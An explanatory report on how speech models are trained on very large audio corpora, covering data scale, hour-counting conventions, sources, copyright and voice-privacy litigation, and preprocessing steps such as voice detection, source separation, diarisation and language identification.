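# Training speech models on hundreds of millions of hours of audio: how the data are prepared and what more data has bought

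## Speech models, the data they learn from and how the corpora have grown

Speech models are neural networks that take in spoken language, produce it, or do both. Dictation, automatic captions, synthetic voices and spoken assistants run on them. Developers train them mostly through pretraining, which uses broad data and comes before any tuning for particular tasks, and usually give the size of that data in hours of audio. In 2015 LibriSpeech, a standard public collection for English, offered about a thousand hours of people reading books aloud. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), from Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, reports pretraining on more than 100 million hours, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a similar figure.

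Most of the audio used to train speech models comes from podcasts, audiobooks, interviews, broadcasts and online video, and was not recorded for training. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI's Kimi team, notes that most audio collections lack transcripts, language tags, speaker labels and segment boundaries, and often contain noise, echo and overlapping speech. How much these problems matter depends on the kind of model the developer wants to train.

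### What each kind of model takes from an hour

A self-supervised encoder trains on audio alone. An encoder turns audio into lists of numbers that other networks can use, and "self-supervised" means that the training exercise comes from the recording itself. *Google USM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes one such exercise. Software divides the audio into short frames and hides some of them. A fixed random matrix maps each hidden frame to a point in a space that contains a fixed set of random reference points, and the number of the nearest reference point becomes the frame's label. The encoder learns to predict that number from the surrounding audio. The matrix and the reference points never change, so the method adds no extra component to train. Zhang and colleagues preferred it for that reason, because the learned equivalent in a rival method took increasing effort to tune as they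 enlarged the model and added languages. They trained their encoder on 12 million hours of untranscribed YouTube audio in more than 300 languages.

Such an encoder does not output words, so a developer who wants a working transcription system must add a component that does and train again on transcribed speech. The transcribed share can be small. *SpeechDx* (2026) reports that wav2vec 2.0, a widely used encoder, was trained on about 60,000 hours of untranscribed audio and then 960 hours with transcripts.

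A speech recognition (ASR) model learns from sound paired with text. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's Whisper model from recordings that already had transcripts on the web. They cut the audio into 30-second pieces, paired each piece with the matching part of the transcript, and trained the model to predict the text from the sound. They argue that variety in the audio makes a model more robust, but variety in transcript quality does not. For example, many web transcripts include the speaker's name, so early Whisper models tended to insert plausible names. These were almost always wrong, because 30 seconds of audio is rarely enough to identify the speaker. A short round of further training on transcripts without speaker names removed the behaviour.

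A speech synthesiser (text-to-speech, or TTS) turns text into sound, the reverse of recognition. It learns to reproduce its training recordings, so background music or a second voice would teach it to produce those too, whereas a recogniser should learn to cope with them. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (OpenMOSS team, 2026) requires every training example to have clean audio of a single speaker and a well-formed transcript faithful to what that speaker says. Unprocessed podcasts and films rarely meet either condition. Voice cloning, in which the model imitates a speaker from a short sample, also requires a second clip of the same person to serve as the sample.

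A speech language model predicts the next piece of audio, or of mixed audio and text, as a text language model predicts the next word. It benefits from long natural recordings because much of what it has to learn, such as how a conversation develops or how a speaker returns to a point, does not fit into a ten-second clip. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) starts from crawled conversational recordings that average about 30 minutes. It keeps only those longer than five minutes whose speech is at least 99% English, which leaves 7 million hours.

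Many speech language models also train on interleaved speech-text data, where stretches of audio alternate with stretches of transcript. For *MOSS-Speech* (2025), the OpenMOSS team used both interleaved data and audio alone. The team made the interleaved data from podcasts, because their cleaner sound gives more reliable automatic transcripts. It cut the podcasts into chunks of three to six seconds, each of which enters training as either audio or text. It used recordings from online video, which are noisier and more varied, at full length and as audio alone.

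Large systems are often trained in several of these stages. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Fun team, describes a recogniser whose encoder is trained first on audio alone, then on audio with transcripts, and is then joined to a text language model that writes the output. A single reported total of hours can therefore include audio used for different purposes.

### Error rates, pseudo-labels and three ways to count hours

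The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the output with a reference transcript, counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the speaker says "she sells sea shells by the shore" and the recogniser writes "today she sells the shells by shore", it has made one insertion, one substitution and one deletion. That is three errors against seven reference words, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of insertions. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so researchers count characters instead and report a character error rate (CER).

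Word error rate (WER) is computed by comparing strings of text, so it counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues therefore standardised spelling and formatting before counting errors. This lowered the WER by up to 50% on several test sets, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts, such as contractions split by a space. They also warned that their rules might favour Whisper's own style of transcription. Published error rates are comparable only if the text was standardised in the same way.

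Evaluators also use WER to test speech synthesisers. They run a recogniser over the synthetic speech and compare its transcript with the text the synthesiser was given. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), from JD.com's Joy Future Academy, reports an average WER of 2.51% on a common test set for voice cloning. Part of any such figure comes from the recogniser's own errors.

People can write the reference transcripts used for testing, but not transcripts for millions of hours of training audio, so developers turn to pseudo-labels. These are transcripts or other labels that a model writes and that training treats as correct. In the basic version, which Zhang and colleagues used for part of their data, a "teacher" recogniser learns from transcribed audio and then transcribes a much larger untranscribed set, and a "student" model trains on both. Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Granary*, ran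 Whisper over public recordings in 25 European languages, and also replaced existing YouTube captions because they judged them unreliable. Tencent's speech team, in the *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), has several recognisers transcribe the same audio and combines their transcripts by vote. A weak label, by contrast, is an unverified transcript that came with the recording, like the web transcripts used to train the first Whisper. In recent papers "labelled" may mean either of these, and seldom means that a person typed out the words.

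Developers can accurately report three different hour counts for the same project. Raw hours are the audio they collect. Retained hours are what remains after processing and filtering, and the retention rate is the share of raw hours that remains. Trained hours are the audio the model processes during training, including repeats.

*MOSS-Speech* gives enough detail to work out the hours collected, kept and trained on. The team collected about 9 million hours and kept roughly 4 million, or about 44%, after using voice activity detection (VAD) to find the parts of each recording that contain speech. The final corpus also included some 142,000 hours of synthetic speech, which the team generated from educational web text because ordinary talk contains little factual knowledge. Training went through the corpus about once with the original text model frozen and twice more with it free to change.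 That makes close to 12 million trained hours, or somewhat fewer if only sound is counted, since text replaces the audio in part of the interleaved data. A single figure for the project's size could therefore be 4, 9 or 12 million hours.

The share of audio kept after filtering varies with the source and the strictness of the filter. Koluguri and colleagues kept 643,000 of 1.06 million hours (60.7%), with the share ranging from 48% to 75% across their three source collections. Trained hours, which count repeated passes over the data, are the figure papers most often omit, though readers can sometimes work them out. Radford and colleagues reported between two and three passes over their data. *ConvexLLM* (2026) presented 32.4 million examples of at most 30 seconds each to its model, for a total of at most about 270,000 hours.

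### From a thousand hours to more than 100 million

LibriSpeech, with 960 hours of training audio from public-domain audiobooks, was typical of academic datasets for years. Combining such datasets still produced fairly small corpora. Radford and colleagues cite an earlier project that merged seven transcribed collections and reached 5,140 hours. Automated pipelines that accepted rougher transcripts brought public corpora to 10,000 and then 30,000 hours in 2021. Datasets without transcripts were already much larger, and one encoder project that year used a million hours. Whisper narrowed the gap in 2022 by training on 680,000 hours of audio with whatever transcripts were available on the web. Of these, 117,000 hours were speech in 96 languages other than English with transcripts in the same language, and another 125,000 were non-English speech paired with English translations.

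| Date | System | Hours | Kind of hours | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | LibriSpeech | 960 | Audiobooks with transcripts | Recognisers |
| 2022 | Whisper, from Radford and colleagues | 680,000 | Retained; weak labels from the web | Recogniser |
| March 2023 | Google USM, from Zhang and colleagues | 12 million, then 90,000 | Untranscribed, then labelled | Encoder, then recogniser |
| 2023 | Whisper large-v3, as given in *ConvexLLM* | 5 million | 1 million weakly labelled, 4 million pseudo-labelled | Recogniser |
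| April 2025 | *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* | About 13 million | Raw; speech, other sounds and music | Speech language model |
| September 2025 | *Fun-ASR Technical Report* | Tens of millions | Untranscribed and pseudo-labelled together | Encoder for a recogniser |
| October 2025 | *MOSS-Speech* | 9 million, then about 4 million | Raw, then retained | Speech language model |
| December 2025 | *MiMo-Audio* | Over 100 million | Speech from many public sources | Speech language model |
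| March 2026 | *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* | Millions | Retained; mostly clean speech with transcripts | Synthesiser |
| April 2026 | *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* | 7 million | Retained; long English conversations | Speech language model |
| April 2026 | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | Over 100 million | Audio-visual material | Model for text, images, sound and video |
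| April 2026 | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | 40 million | Pseudo-labelled | Audio encoder of the same model |
| Autumn 2026 | *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* | Millions | Speech with machine transcripts | Synthesiser |
| November 2026 | *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* | Tens of millions | Untranscribed for the encoder, pseudo-labelled for the recogniser | Recogniser |

Nearly all of the growth since 2022 is in audio that needs no transcript or that a machine transcribed. Google used fewer labelled hours (90,000) than Whisper, although Google's total was many times larger. Alibaba's Tongyi Fun team pretrained on tens of millions of hours, but in the last stage that adjusted the recogniser's encoder it used only the roughly 3 million hours whose transcripts it considered high quality after checking them with three recognisers. The synthesisers in the table were trained on fewer hours than the recognisers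 and speech language models, as expected given the stricter requirements for their recordings. The size of the difference is unclear because "millions" is too imprecise.

The figures in these rows are not directly comparable. Kimi-Audio's 13 million hours are raw, while the 7 million in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* had already been filtered, so the second corpus may well be larger if both were measured the same way. Xiaomi's team writes "over one hundred million" hours in its abstract and "hundreds of millions" in its description of the data. The larger figure probably refers to audio before filtering. Alibaba's 100 million hours are audio-visual, and the total does not show how much of that contains speech. "Tens of millions" of hours could mean 20 million or 90 million.

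Separately trained components make the comparison even harder. Besides its main corpus, Xiaomi reports over 11 million hours for the network that converts sound into audio tokens (discrete codes for short stretches of sound) and over 7 million for a synthesiser that produced dialogue data. These sets may overlap, so their hours cannot simply be added together. Other systems use pretrained components whose training hours are not included in their own totals. *ConvexLLM* used at most 270,000 hours of its own, but its encoder comes from Whisper large-v3, which was trained on 5 million hours. Kimi-Audio also takes part of its input from a Whisper encoder.

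Some developers publish no total. *ConvexLLM* compares the audio hours reported for rival systems and has no figure for NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, OpenBMB's MiniCPM-o 2.6 or Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model from the Alibaba team that now reports 100 million hours. OpenBMB gives the scale for MiniCPM-o 4.5, the successor to version 2.6, only as millions of hours. The comparison covers only models with publicly released weights, so it provides no evidence about the audio used to train OpenAI's and Google's closed voice models.

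## What 100 million hours amounts to and where it can come from

A hundred million hours is about 11,400 years of continuous sound. The table converts those hours into tokens, words, disk space and computing time. Each row depends on an assumption, and some are rough.

| Quantity | Assumption | One hour | 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the main model | 6.25 a second | 22,500 | 2.25 trillion |
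| Audio codes | 200 a second | 720,000 | 72 trillion |
| Words | 150 a minute, without pauses | 9,000 | 900 billion |
| Text tokens | Four for every three words | 12,000 | 1.2 trillion |
| Uncompressed audio | 16 kHz, 16-bit, mono | 115 MB | 11.5 PB |
| Uncompressed audio, higher quality | 24 kHz, 16-bit, mono | 173 MB | 17.3 PB |
| Compressed audio | 32 kbit/s | 14.4 MB | 1.44 PB |
| Audio codes on disk | 1.55 kbit/s | 0.7 MB | 70 TB |
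| Transcription | 1,000 times real time | 3.6 GPU-seconds | 100,000 GPU-hours |

### Tokens and words

The two audio token rates come from *MiMo-Audio*. Its tokeniser, the network that converts sound into codes, divides each second into 25 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, or 200 codes a second. Feeding these to a large language model one at a time would take a great deal of computation, so Xiaomi's team joins every four neighbouring frames, or 32 codes, into a patch that takes up one position in the model's input. When the model generates speech, a smaller network turns each position back into 32 codes. The main model therefore handles 6.25 positions per second of audio. At that rate, 100 million hours comes to 2.25 trillion positions, close to the 2.4 trillion audio tokens that the team reports for its second training stage.

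The grouping also determines how much audio fits into one training example. Xiaomi used sequences of 8,192 positions, which hold nearly 22 minutes of audio at one patch per position but would hold 41 seconds at one code per position. The same recordings can appear as 2.25 trillion tokens in one paper and 72 trillion in another, so a token total for audio means little without the token rate.

The word count is less certain. English narration typically runs at 150 words a minute, but the total falls to 0.96 trillion text tokens at 120 words a minute and rises to 1.44 trillion at 180. The estimate also assumes continuous speech. At the 44% retention rate of *MOSS-Speech*, 100 million raw hours would yield just over half a trillion text tokens.

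Text corpora contain far more language. Alibaba's Qwen team reported pretraining its Qwen3 text models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. Matching that would take 3 billion hours of uninterrupted speech, 30 times as much as 100 million hours. An hour of speech comes to about 50 kilobytes of plain text, less than a two-thousandth the size of the uncompressed audio.

Each text token in a transcript corresponds to about two positions, or 60 codes, of speech. Most of those codes describe what the transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's voice, the intonation, the pace and the sound of the room. Speech synthesisers and spoken assistants need that information, but it adds very little to a model's learning of facts and reasoning. This helps to explain why Xiaomi started from an already trained text model, MiMo-7B-Base, and kept text in the training mixture throughout.

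### Storage and transcription time

Speech recognisers usually take audio at 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements a second. At two bytes per measurement, an hour takes up 115 MB and 100 million hours take up 11.5 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes). Speech generation benefits from a higher rate. Xiaomi's tokeniser takes audio at 24 kHz, which requires 50% more storage.

Few developers need to store the audio uncompressed, because podcasts and online video arrive already compressed. At 32 kbit/s, a reasonable rate for speech, the corpus shrinks to 1.44 PB. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would download it in about 13 days, compared with about 107 days for the uncompressed audio.

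Audio codes are smaller still. In each of Xiaomi's frames, the first two codes select from 1,024 entries (10 bits each) and the other six from 128 (7 bits each). That makes 62 bits a frame and 1.55 kbit a second, so the codes for 100 million hours would fit in about 70 terabytes. But codes are only useful with the tokeniser that made them. A developer who deletes the recordings to save space cannot later switch to a better tokeniser or transcribe the audio again with a better recogniser.

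Evaluators measure a recogniser's speed in hours of audio transcribed per hour of computing. At 1,000 times real time, 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) would transcribe the 100-million-hour corpus in 100 hours. Current recognisers can be faster. NVIDIA lists 3,386 times real time for Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, a small recogniser from before 2026, and at that speed the corpus would take about 29,500 GPU-hours. *Nvidia releases all-in-one adaptable Nemotron 3.5 audio transcription and translation model* (Dotson, 2026) gives NVIDIA's figure for a 2026 model, which in compressed form transcribes 100 hours of audio in under three minutes on one Blackwell data-centre GPU. That is more than 2,000 times real time, or less than 50,000 GPU-hours for the corpus. The newer model is slower than Parakeet but also labels speakers and can translate.

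Both speeds are the developer's own figures, and a real pipeline will probably run slower. Independent figures are scarce. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that evaluations of recognisers rarely report efficiency. A companion post, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard*, found that the most accurate English recognisers used a large language model to write the output and tended to be slower than simpler designs. Developers who compare the output of several recognisers must also pay to run each one. Even so, at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one pass over 100 million hours at 2,000 times real time costs about $150,000. That is small compared with the cost of training a large model, so transcription is unlikely to limit the size of a corpus.

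### How much recorded speech exists

Online video is by far the largest source. YouTube's published upload rate, which dates from around 2019, is more than 500 hours of video a minute. At that rate, users add about 263 million hours a year, more than two and a half times Xiaomi's corpus. YouTube does not publish how much of this is speech or how much is in each language, and much of it must be music, games, near-silence and copies of other videos. If a tenth were usable speech, a year of uploads would yield 26 million hours, and four years would be enough for a corpus of 100 million.

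Podcasts hold less audio, but a larger share of it is speech. Listen Notes, a podcast search engine, had indexed well over 100 million episodes by 2024. If each episode runs half an hour, the average length of the crawled conversations used in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, they total more than 50 million hours across all languages. That project had 7 million hours of English conversation left after filtering, so a single developer can obtain at least several million hours.

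Audiobooks could not supply 100 million hours, since even a million titles of ten hours each would total only 10 million. Broadcasting produces more. A station on air around the clock broadcasts 8,760 hours a year, so 1,000 stations would reach 100 million in a little over eleven years. But much of that is music or repeats, and stations do not keep or publish all of it.

Parliaments are a useful source because many publish word-for-word transcripts written by people. For *WorldSpeech*, Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gathered recordings from 79 parliamentary and public-domain sources across 82 countries, including the US-funded broadcasters Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. They ended up with 65,000 hours of audio matched to transcripts. They found that many governments restrict access, publish no transcripts or take recordings offline.

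Commissioning speech solves the problem of permission, but the cost rises with every hour. Recording 100 million hours in a year would take 50,000 people speaking for 2,000 hours each. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages alone would be $2 billion. Developers can also license existing archives, which should be cheaper, but they rarely disclose the hours or prices involved.

Speech collections that anyone can download are tiny by comparison. This table uses counts that Asonitis and colleagues compiled, and the last column shows how many languages have a substantial amount of audio.

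| Public collection | Main source | Hours | Languages | Languages with at least 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEL | Open speech data, mostly untranscribed | 950,000 | 24 | 23 |
| YODAS | YouTube | 369,500 | 149 | 13 |
| WorldSpeech | Parliaments, broadcasters, audiobooks | 65,000 | 76 | 24 |
| EuroSpeech | Parliaments | 61,000 | 22 | 20 |
| MLS | Audiobooks | 50,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading aloud | 22,100 | 134 | 8 |

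The smaller public corpora they list bring the total to about 1.75 million hours, even if no recording appears in more than one collection. That is under 2% of 100 million. The public supply is growing slowly. Dotson reports that Granary v2, the new edition of NVIDIA's open dataset, lists 463,062 hours in 48 languages from 16 existing collections. Xiaomi's corpus must therefore consist almost entirely of recordings that nobody had packaged for training. The team names the types of source it used but not the hours from each or the terms on which it obtained the recordings.

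A few languages account for most of the hours. Only 13 of the 149 languages in YODAS have 1,000 hours or more, and 125 have fewer than 50. About 64% of the hours used to train the first Whisper model paired English speech with English text. Datasets that cover more languages usually have very little audio in each. Meta's MMS-Lab data covers 1,107 languages, but they average about 40 hours each and all have fewer than 200. Crawling the same platforms further will mostly add hours in languages that already have plenty, so a corpus of 100 million hours can still have almost nothing in most of the world's languages.

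### Copyright and scraped recordings

The legally safest large source of online speech is videos whose uploaders chose a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse with credit to the author. The YODAS and YouTube-Commons collections draw on such videos, and NVIDIA's Granary team filtered both for its own dataset. YODAS holds less than 0.4% of 100 million hours. Uploaders can also attach the licence to footage they don't own, in which case it gives the developer no permission.

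Nearly everything else on the platforms is under ordinary copyright. YouTube lets people watch a video but does not normally provide the file, so collecting the audio of a million videos requires software that extracts it from the stream, which is called stream ripping. YouTube's terms of service prohibit this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add 'Stream Ripping' Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). Breaking those terms is mainly a matter between YouTube and the user. Copyright owners have instead turned to Section 1201(a) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

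These cases centre on YouTube's "rolling cipher". According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, the record labels say that the cipher hides the address of the underlying media file, and that free tools such as YT-DLP get around it. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, replied that Section 1201(a) covers controls on access, whereas the cipher only hinders copying, since anybody can watch the videos. The distinction matters because the Act forbids bypassing access controls but not copy controls.

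YouTube creators suing OpenAI over its video generator Sora answered that argument in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026). They say the cipher runs every time someone watches a video, so ordinary viewers pass through the control by using YouTube's player. They argue that permission to stream a video does not include permission to download the underlying file, and that one measure can restrict both access and copying. They add that fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, is not a defense to a Section 1201 claim. If courts agree, a developer could win the right to train on a recording and still owe damages for how it obtained the file. The labels suing Suno want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated every download as a separate act, the theoretical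 maximum for a million recordings would be $2.5 billion.

Judges in New York, Massachusetts and California let such claims go ahead during 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that in April Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss Sony's claim against Udio, another music generator. On August 18 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allowed Universal and Sony to add a stream-ripping claim against Suno, which had told the labels that it downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools. Saylor left the main point open, writing that the final answer "will require a developed factual record" because the tools might turn out to reach the audio by authorised means. He also refused to let the labels add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case, to avoid delaying a ruling on fair use.

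Developers of video generators have fared no better at this stage. A California court ruled against Snap in August, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), and judges turned down similar requests from ByteDance and Apple in October. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports a narrow finding, that the creators had plausibly alleged that ByteDance bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections. The court in San Jose is due to hear OpenAI's motion on December 17, 2026.

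These US decisions address only whether the allegations are plausible enough to proceed, not whether a company broke the law. The claims may be hard to prove when a developer has not disclosed its sources. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reported that Amazon, facing a parallel suit in Seattle, called the creators' case speculative because they had not tied the company to particular datasets. The suits are about music and video, but the legal theory does not depend on what the model produces. A speech-model developer that extracted podcasts or interviews from YouTube in the same way would be open to the same claim.

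The Munich Regional Court went further on July 31, 2026, ruling largely in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, against Suno. Both sides agreed that Suno had trained on six well-known songs and had stream-ripped them from YouTube. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the court held that storing the songs in the model infringed the right of reproduction, and that Suno must stop using them without consent and pay damages. Suno had argued that its use was covered by the exceptions for text and data mining, which permit some copying for automated analysis. The judgment is not yet final. The court also based its ruling partly on outputs that closely resembled the songs, and a recogniser that only writes transcripts would be unlikely to produce anything comparable.

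US courts have not settled whether training itself is fair use. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) reviewed three decisions from 2025 and found that they pointed in different directions. One went against ROSS, a legal research company that had trained its system on a rival publisher's material, and ROSS appealed. IPWatchdog concluded that developers have a weaker case when their system replicates the rightsholder's core product. By that reasoning, a synthesiser trained on audiobooks seems to carry more legal risk than a recogniser trained on the same files, because the synthesiser can replace a narrator. Judge Saylor expects both sides in the Suno case to seek a ruling on fair use before trial. That ruling may be the first to deal with large-scale training on sound recordings.

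### Voices as personal data

Copyright belongs to whoever made or bought the recording, who is often not the person speaking. Speakers may have separate rights in their voices, and a Creative Commons licence does not cover these, because an uploader cannot waive an interview guest's privacy rights.

The strictest US law that claimants have used so far is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to get a written release before it collects a person's voiceprint, a set of measurements that identifies someone by voice. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine companies under the Act. Capitol News Illinois lists the companies as Amazon, Adobe, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Samsung, Meta, ElevenLabs and NVIDIA.

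The biometric privacy suits bear on speech models more directly than the YouTube cases do. The *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by the law firm Loevy, alleges that NVIDIA took in hundreds of thousands of hours of speech and extracted the speakers' voiceprints. It objects to NVIDIA's synthesisers and to its Canary and Parakeet recognisers. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation about several Meta systems, including the Massively Multilingual Speech model. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that musicians had already brought similar cases against Google, Suno and Udio's owner.

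Much will depend on what counts as extracting a voiceprint. A recogniser can work without identifying the speaker, so its developers can argue that training one never identifies anybody. That argument is harder to make for a synthesiser built for voice cloning. It may also be harder for the software that prepares the data, because diarisation, the step that works out who speaks when, commonly computes a numerical profile of each voice and groups similar ones. *MiMo-Audio* lists diarisation in its pipeline, as do many similar projects. A court could find that the profile is a voiceprint even if the developer deletes it afterwards and the finished model cannot recognise anyone.

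The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation starts from a broader definition, under which a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis even to store it. Biometric data used to identify someone uniquely gets more protection, and a company may generally process it only with explicit consent or under a short list of exceptions. Consent is hardly practical for scraped audio, because the developer usually does not know who the speakers are and would have to collect more personal data about them to find out.

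## Turning raw recordings into usable segments

The files a developer collects range from short clips to broadcasts of more than ten hours, and they vary in format and loudness. Before a model can train on them, software has to find the speech, clean it where necessary, work out who is speaking and in what language, and cut it into pieces of a suitable length. Most projects use some version of the same six steps, but in different orders, and they discard different amounts of audio.

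### Format and loudness

The first step is to decode every file to one sampling rate and mix stereo down to a single channel. Speech-synthesis projects choose a higher rate than the 16 kHz usual for recognition, because a recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. *Emilia2* (2026), an open speech-synthesis dataset of 229,000 hours, excludes any source file below 24 kHz. A file's stated rate can be misleading, because saving a telephone call as a 48 kHz file does not restore the missing frequencies. *PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by measuring how much high-frequency content each recording has. Without such a check, a synthesiser learns to produce dull, telephone-like voices.

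Converting the sample rate takes little compute, but it can permanently remove detail. For *SwanVoice*, a ByteDance speech synthesiser, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the original rate wherever they can and convert to 24 kHz only at the end.

Loudness also varies widely between sources. In *Emilia*, the predecessor of *Emilia2*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) adjust each recording by up to 3 decibels towards a common average level, then divide the waveform by its highest peak. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* describes the same procedure. As written, the second step cancels the first, because dividing by the peak gives the same waveform whatever gain came before it, unless that gain caused clipping. The final level then depends on the loudest moment, so a slammed door can leave the rest of an interview quiet.

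### Finding the speech

A voice activity detector is a small neural network that estimates, for each short frame of audio, the probability that it contains speech. Software keeps the frames above a threshold, joins neighbouring ones into segments and discards the rest. *Emilia2* reports that its detector's start and end points differed from reference boundaries by about 24 milliseconds. The detector processed an hour of audio in about 28 seconds, which makes this one of the least compute-intensive steps.

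A strict threshold for detecting speech loses quiet speakers and the edges of words, while a loose one lets in music and applause, which can cause a recogniser to output text that nobody said. Losing the edges makes transcripts stop early. In an existing public collection, Koluguri and colleagues found a transcript of a parliamentary debate that lacked the closing sentences. They added a margin of 400 milliseconds to the detected speech, which minimised this truncation.

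Voice detection can remove more hours from a raw crawl than any other step. In *MOSS-Speech*, it cut 9 million hours to roughly 4 million, using a detector the OpenMOSS team built on pyannote, an open diarisation toolkit. About 3.8 million hours of real recordings reached the training corpus, 1.5 million mainly from podcasts and 2.3 million mainly from video. The team does not report how much of the 5 million hours removed was silence or music and how much was speech the detector missed. In a test on 667 hours of audio, He and colleagues lost only 22% to diarisation and detection together. The difference is probably due more to the sources than to the detectors.

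### Separating voice from music

Source separation takes a mixture of sounds and estimates the part that is voice. The tools come largely from music production, where people use them to extract the vocals from a song. Speech enhancement, a closely related technique, suppresses noise and echo. In the test by He and colleagues, separation raised the average automatic quality score from 2.52 to 2.88 on a scale of 1 to 5.

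Separation can take a lot of computing. In *Sommelier*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) considered Meta's SAM-Audio for an open pipeline aimed at conversational models. It needed 0.73 seconds of computing per second of audio on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so 100 million hours would take 73 million GPU-hours. They chose a faster model, Demucs, and found that it worked much better on full two-minute stretches than on short segments.

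Separation can also damage speech that was already clean. The voice may come out muffled or watery, with breaths missing or traces of melody left behind, and a synthesiser trained on the result will reproduce those faults. Jung and colleagues therefore run a classifier first and separate only the segments it gives a probability of music above 0.3. For PilotTTS, Li and colleagues likewise enhance only segments that do poorly on quality checks. *Emilia2* instead separates every recording and trains on the extracted voice.

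Moonshot AI's Kimi team found that enhancement removed the background sounds and music that its model was supposed to learn to understand. According to the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, the team solved this by choosing at random, with equal probability, between the original and the enhanced version during pretraining. The OpenMOSS team uses its enhanced copy mainly to make diarisation more accurate, and measures audio quality on the original because enhancement can distort the score.

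### Working out who speaks when

Diarisation systems commonly have three parts. One network marks where each voice starts and stops within a window of a few seconds. A second computes a numerical voice profile, or embedding, for each stretch of speech. A clustering algorithm then groups similar embeddings, and each group gets its own speaker label.

*DiariZen Explained* (2026), a tutorial on an open diarisation system, works through 30 seconds of a four-person meeting recorded with a distant microphone. The system found all four speakers and produced 13 segments, ranging from 0.14 to nearly 13 seconds. Two people were talking at once in 28% of the frames. The network assigns each frame to one of 11 classes: one for no speech, four for single speakers and six for pairs, with no class for three people talking at once.

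The usual measure is the diarisation error rate, which is the total of missed speech, false detections and speech credited to the wrong person, divided by the total speaking time. Jung and colleagues measured 8.4% for pyannote 3.1 and 7.2% for NVIDIA's Sortformer on recordings with up to four speakers. The rates rose to 20.2% and 16.9% for utterances of a second or less, such as the "yeah" and "right" that listeners say while someone else talks. The errors are therefore concentrated in the speech that makes a recording sound like a conversation.

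The Kimi team found three typical faults in pyannote's output and wrote a repair for each:

- **One person with several labels.** The team merges two groups when the similarity of their average embeddings exceeds 0.6.
- **Two people in one segment.** It divides segments into chunks of 1.5 seconds and reassigns neighbouring chunks whose similarity falls below 0.5.
- **Segments of impractical length**, some under a second and others over 100. It joins neighbouring segments from the same speaker, stopping at about 27 seconds or at a silence of more than two.

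Clustering gets worse as recordings get longer. More people appear, and one person's voice changes with mood and distance from the microphone, so embeddings of the same speaker spread out and begin to overlap with those of others. For this reason, *LongCap* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that describes hours of audio, splits recordings at 20 minutes before clustering. Labels then start afresh in each piece, so "speaker 1" in the first 20 minutes may be "speaker 3" in the next, and anyone who needs consistent names for the whole recording has to match the labels across pieces.

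A dialogue synthesiser trained on recordings with diarisation errors learns to change voices at the wrong moment. Li and colleagues found that SwanVoice had difficulty learning speaker changes from real conversations, so they trained it first on about 2 million hours of single-speaker audio, then added artificial dialogues made by joining single-speaker clips, and used real conversations last.

### Identifying the language

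A classifier, or a speech recogniser such as Whisper, labels each segment or recording with a language. The label often determines which recogniser transcribes the audio, and an incorrect label can produce a fluent transcript in the wrong language.

The language classifier used for *Emilia2* is 97.2% accurate on a standard test of read sentences in 82 languages. On a sample of the team's own audio in nine widely spoken languages, it was 93.5% accurate, even after the team set aside every label with a confidence below 0.8. An older classifier, SpeechBrain, was 86.9% accurate on the same sample. The *Emilia2* classifier's accuracy ranged from 87.3% for German to 100% for English, but these figures are rough because each language had only 50 to 100 items.

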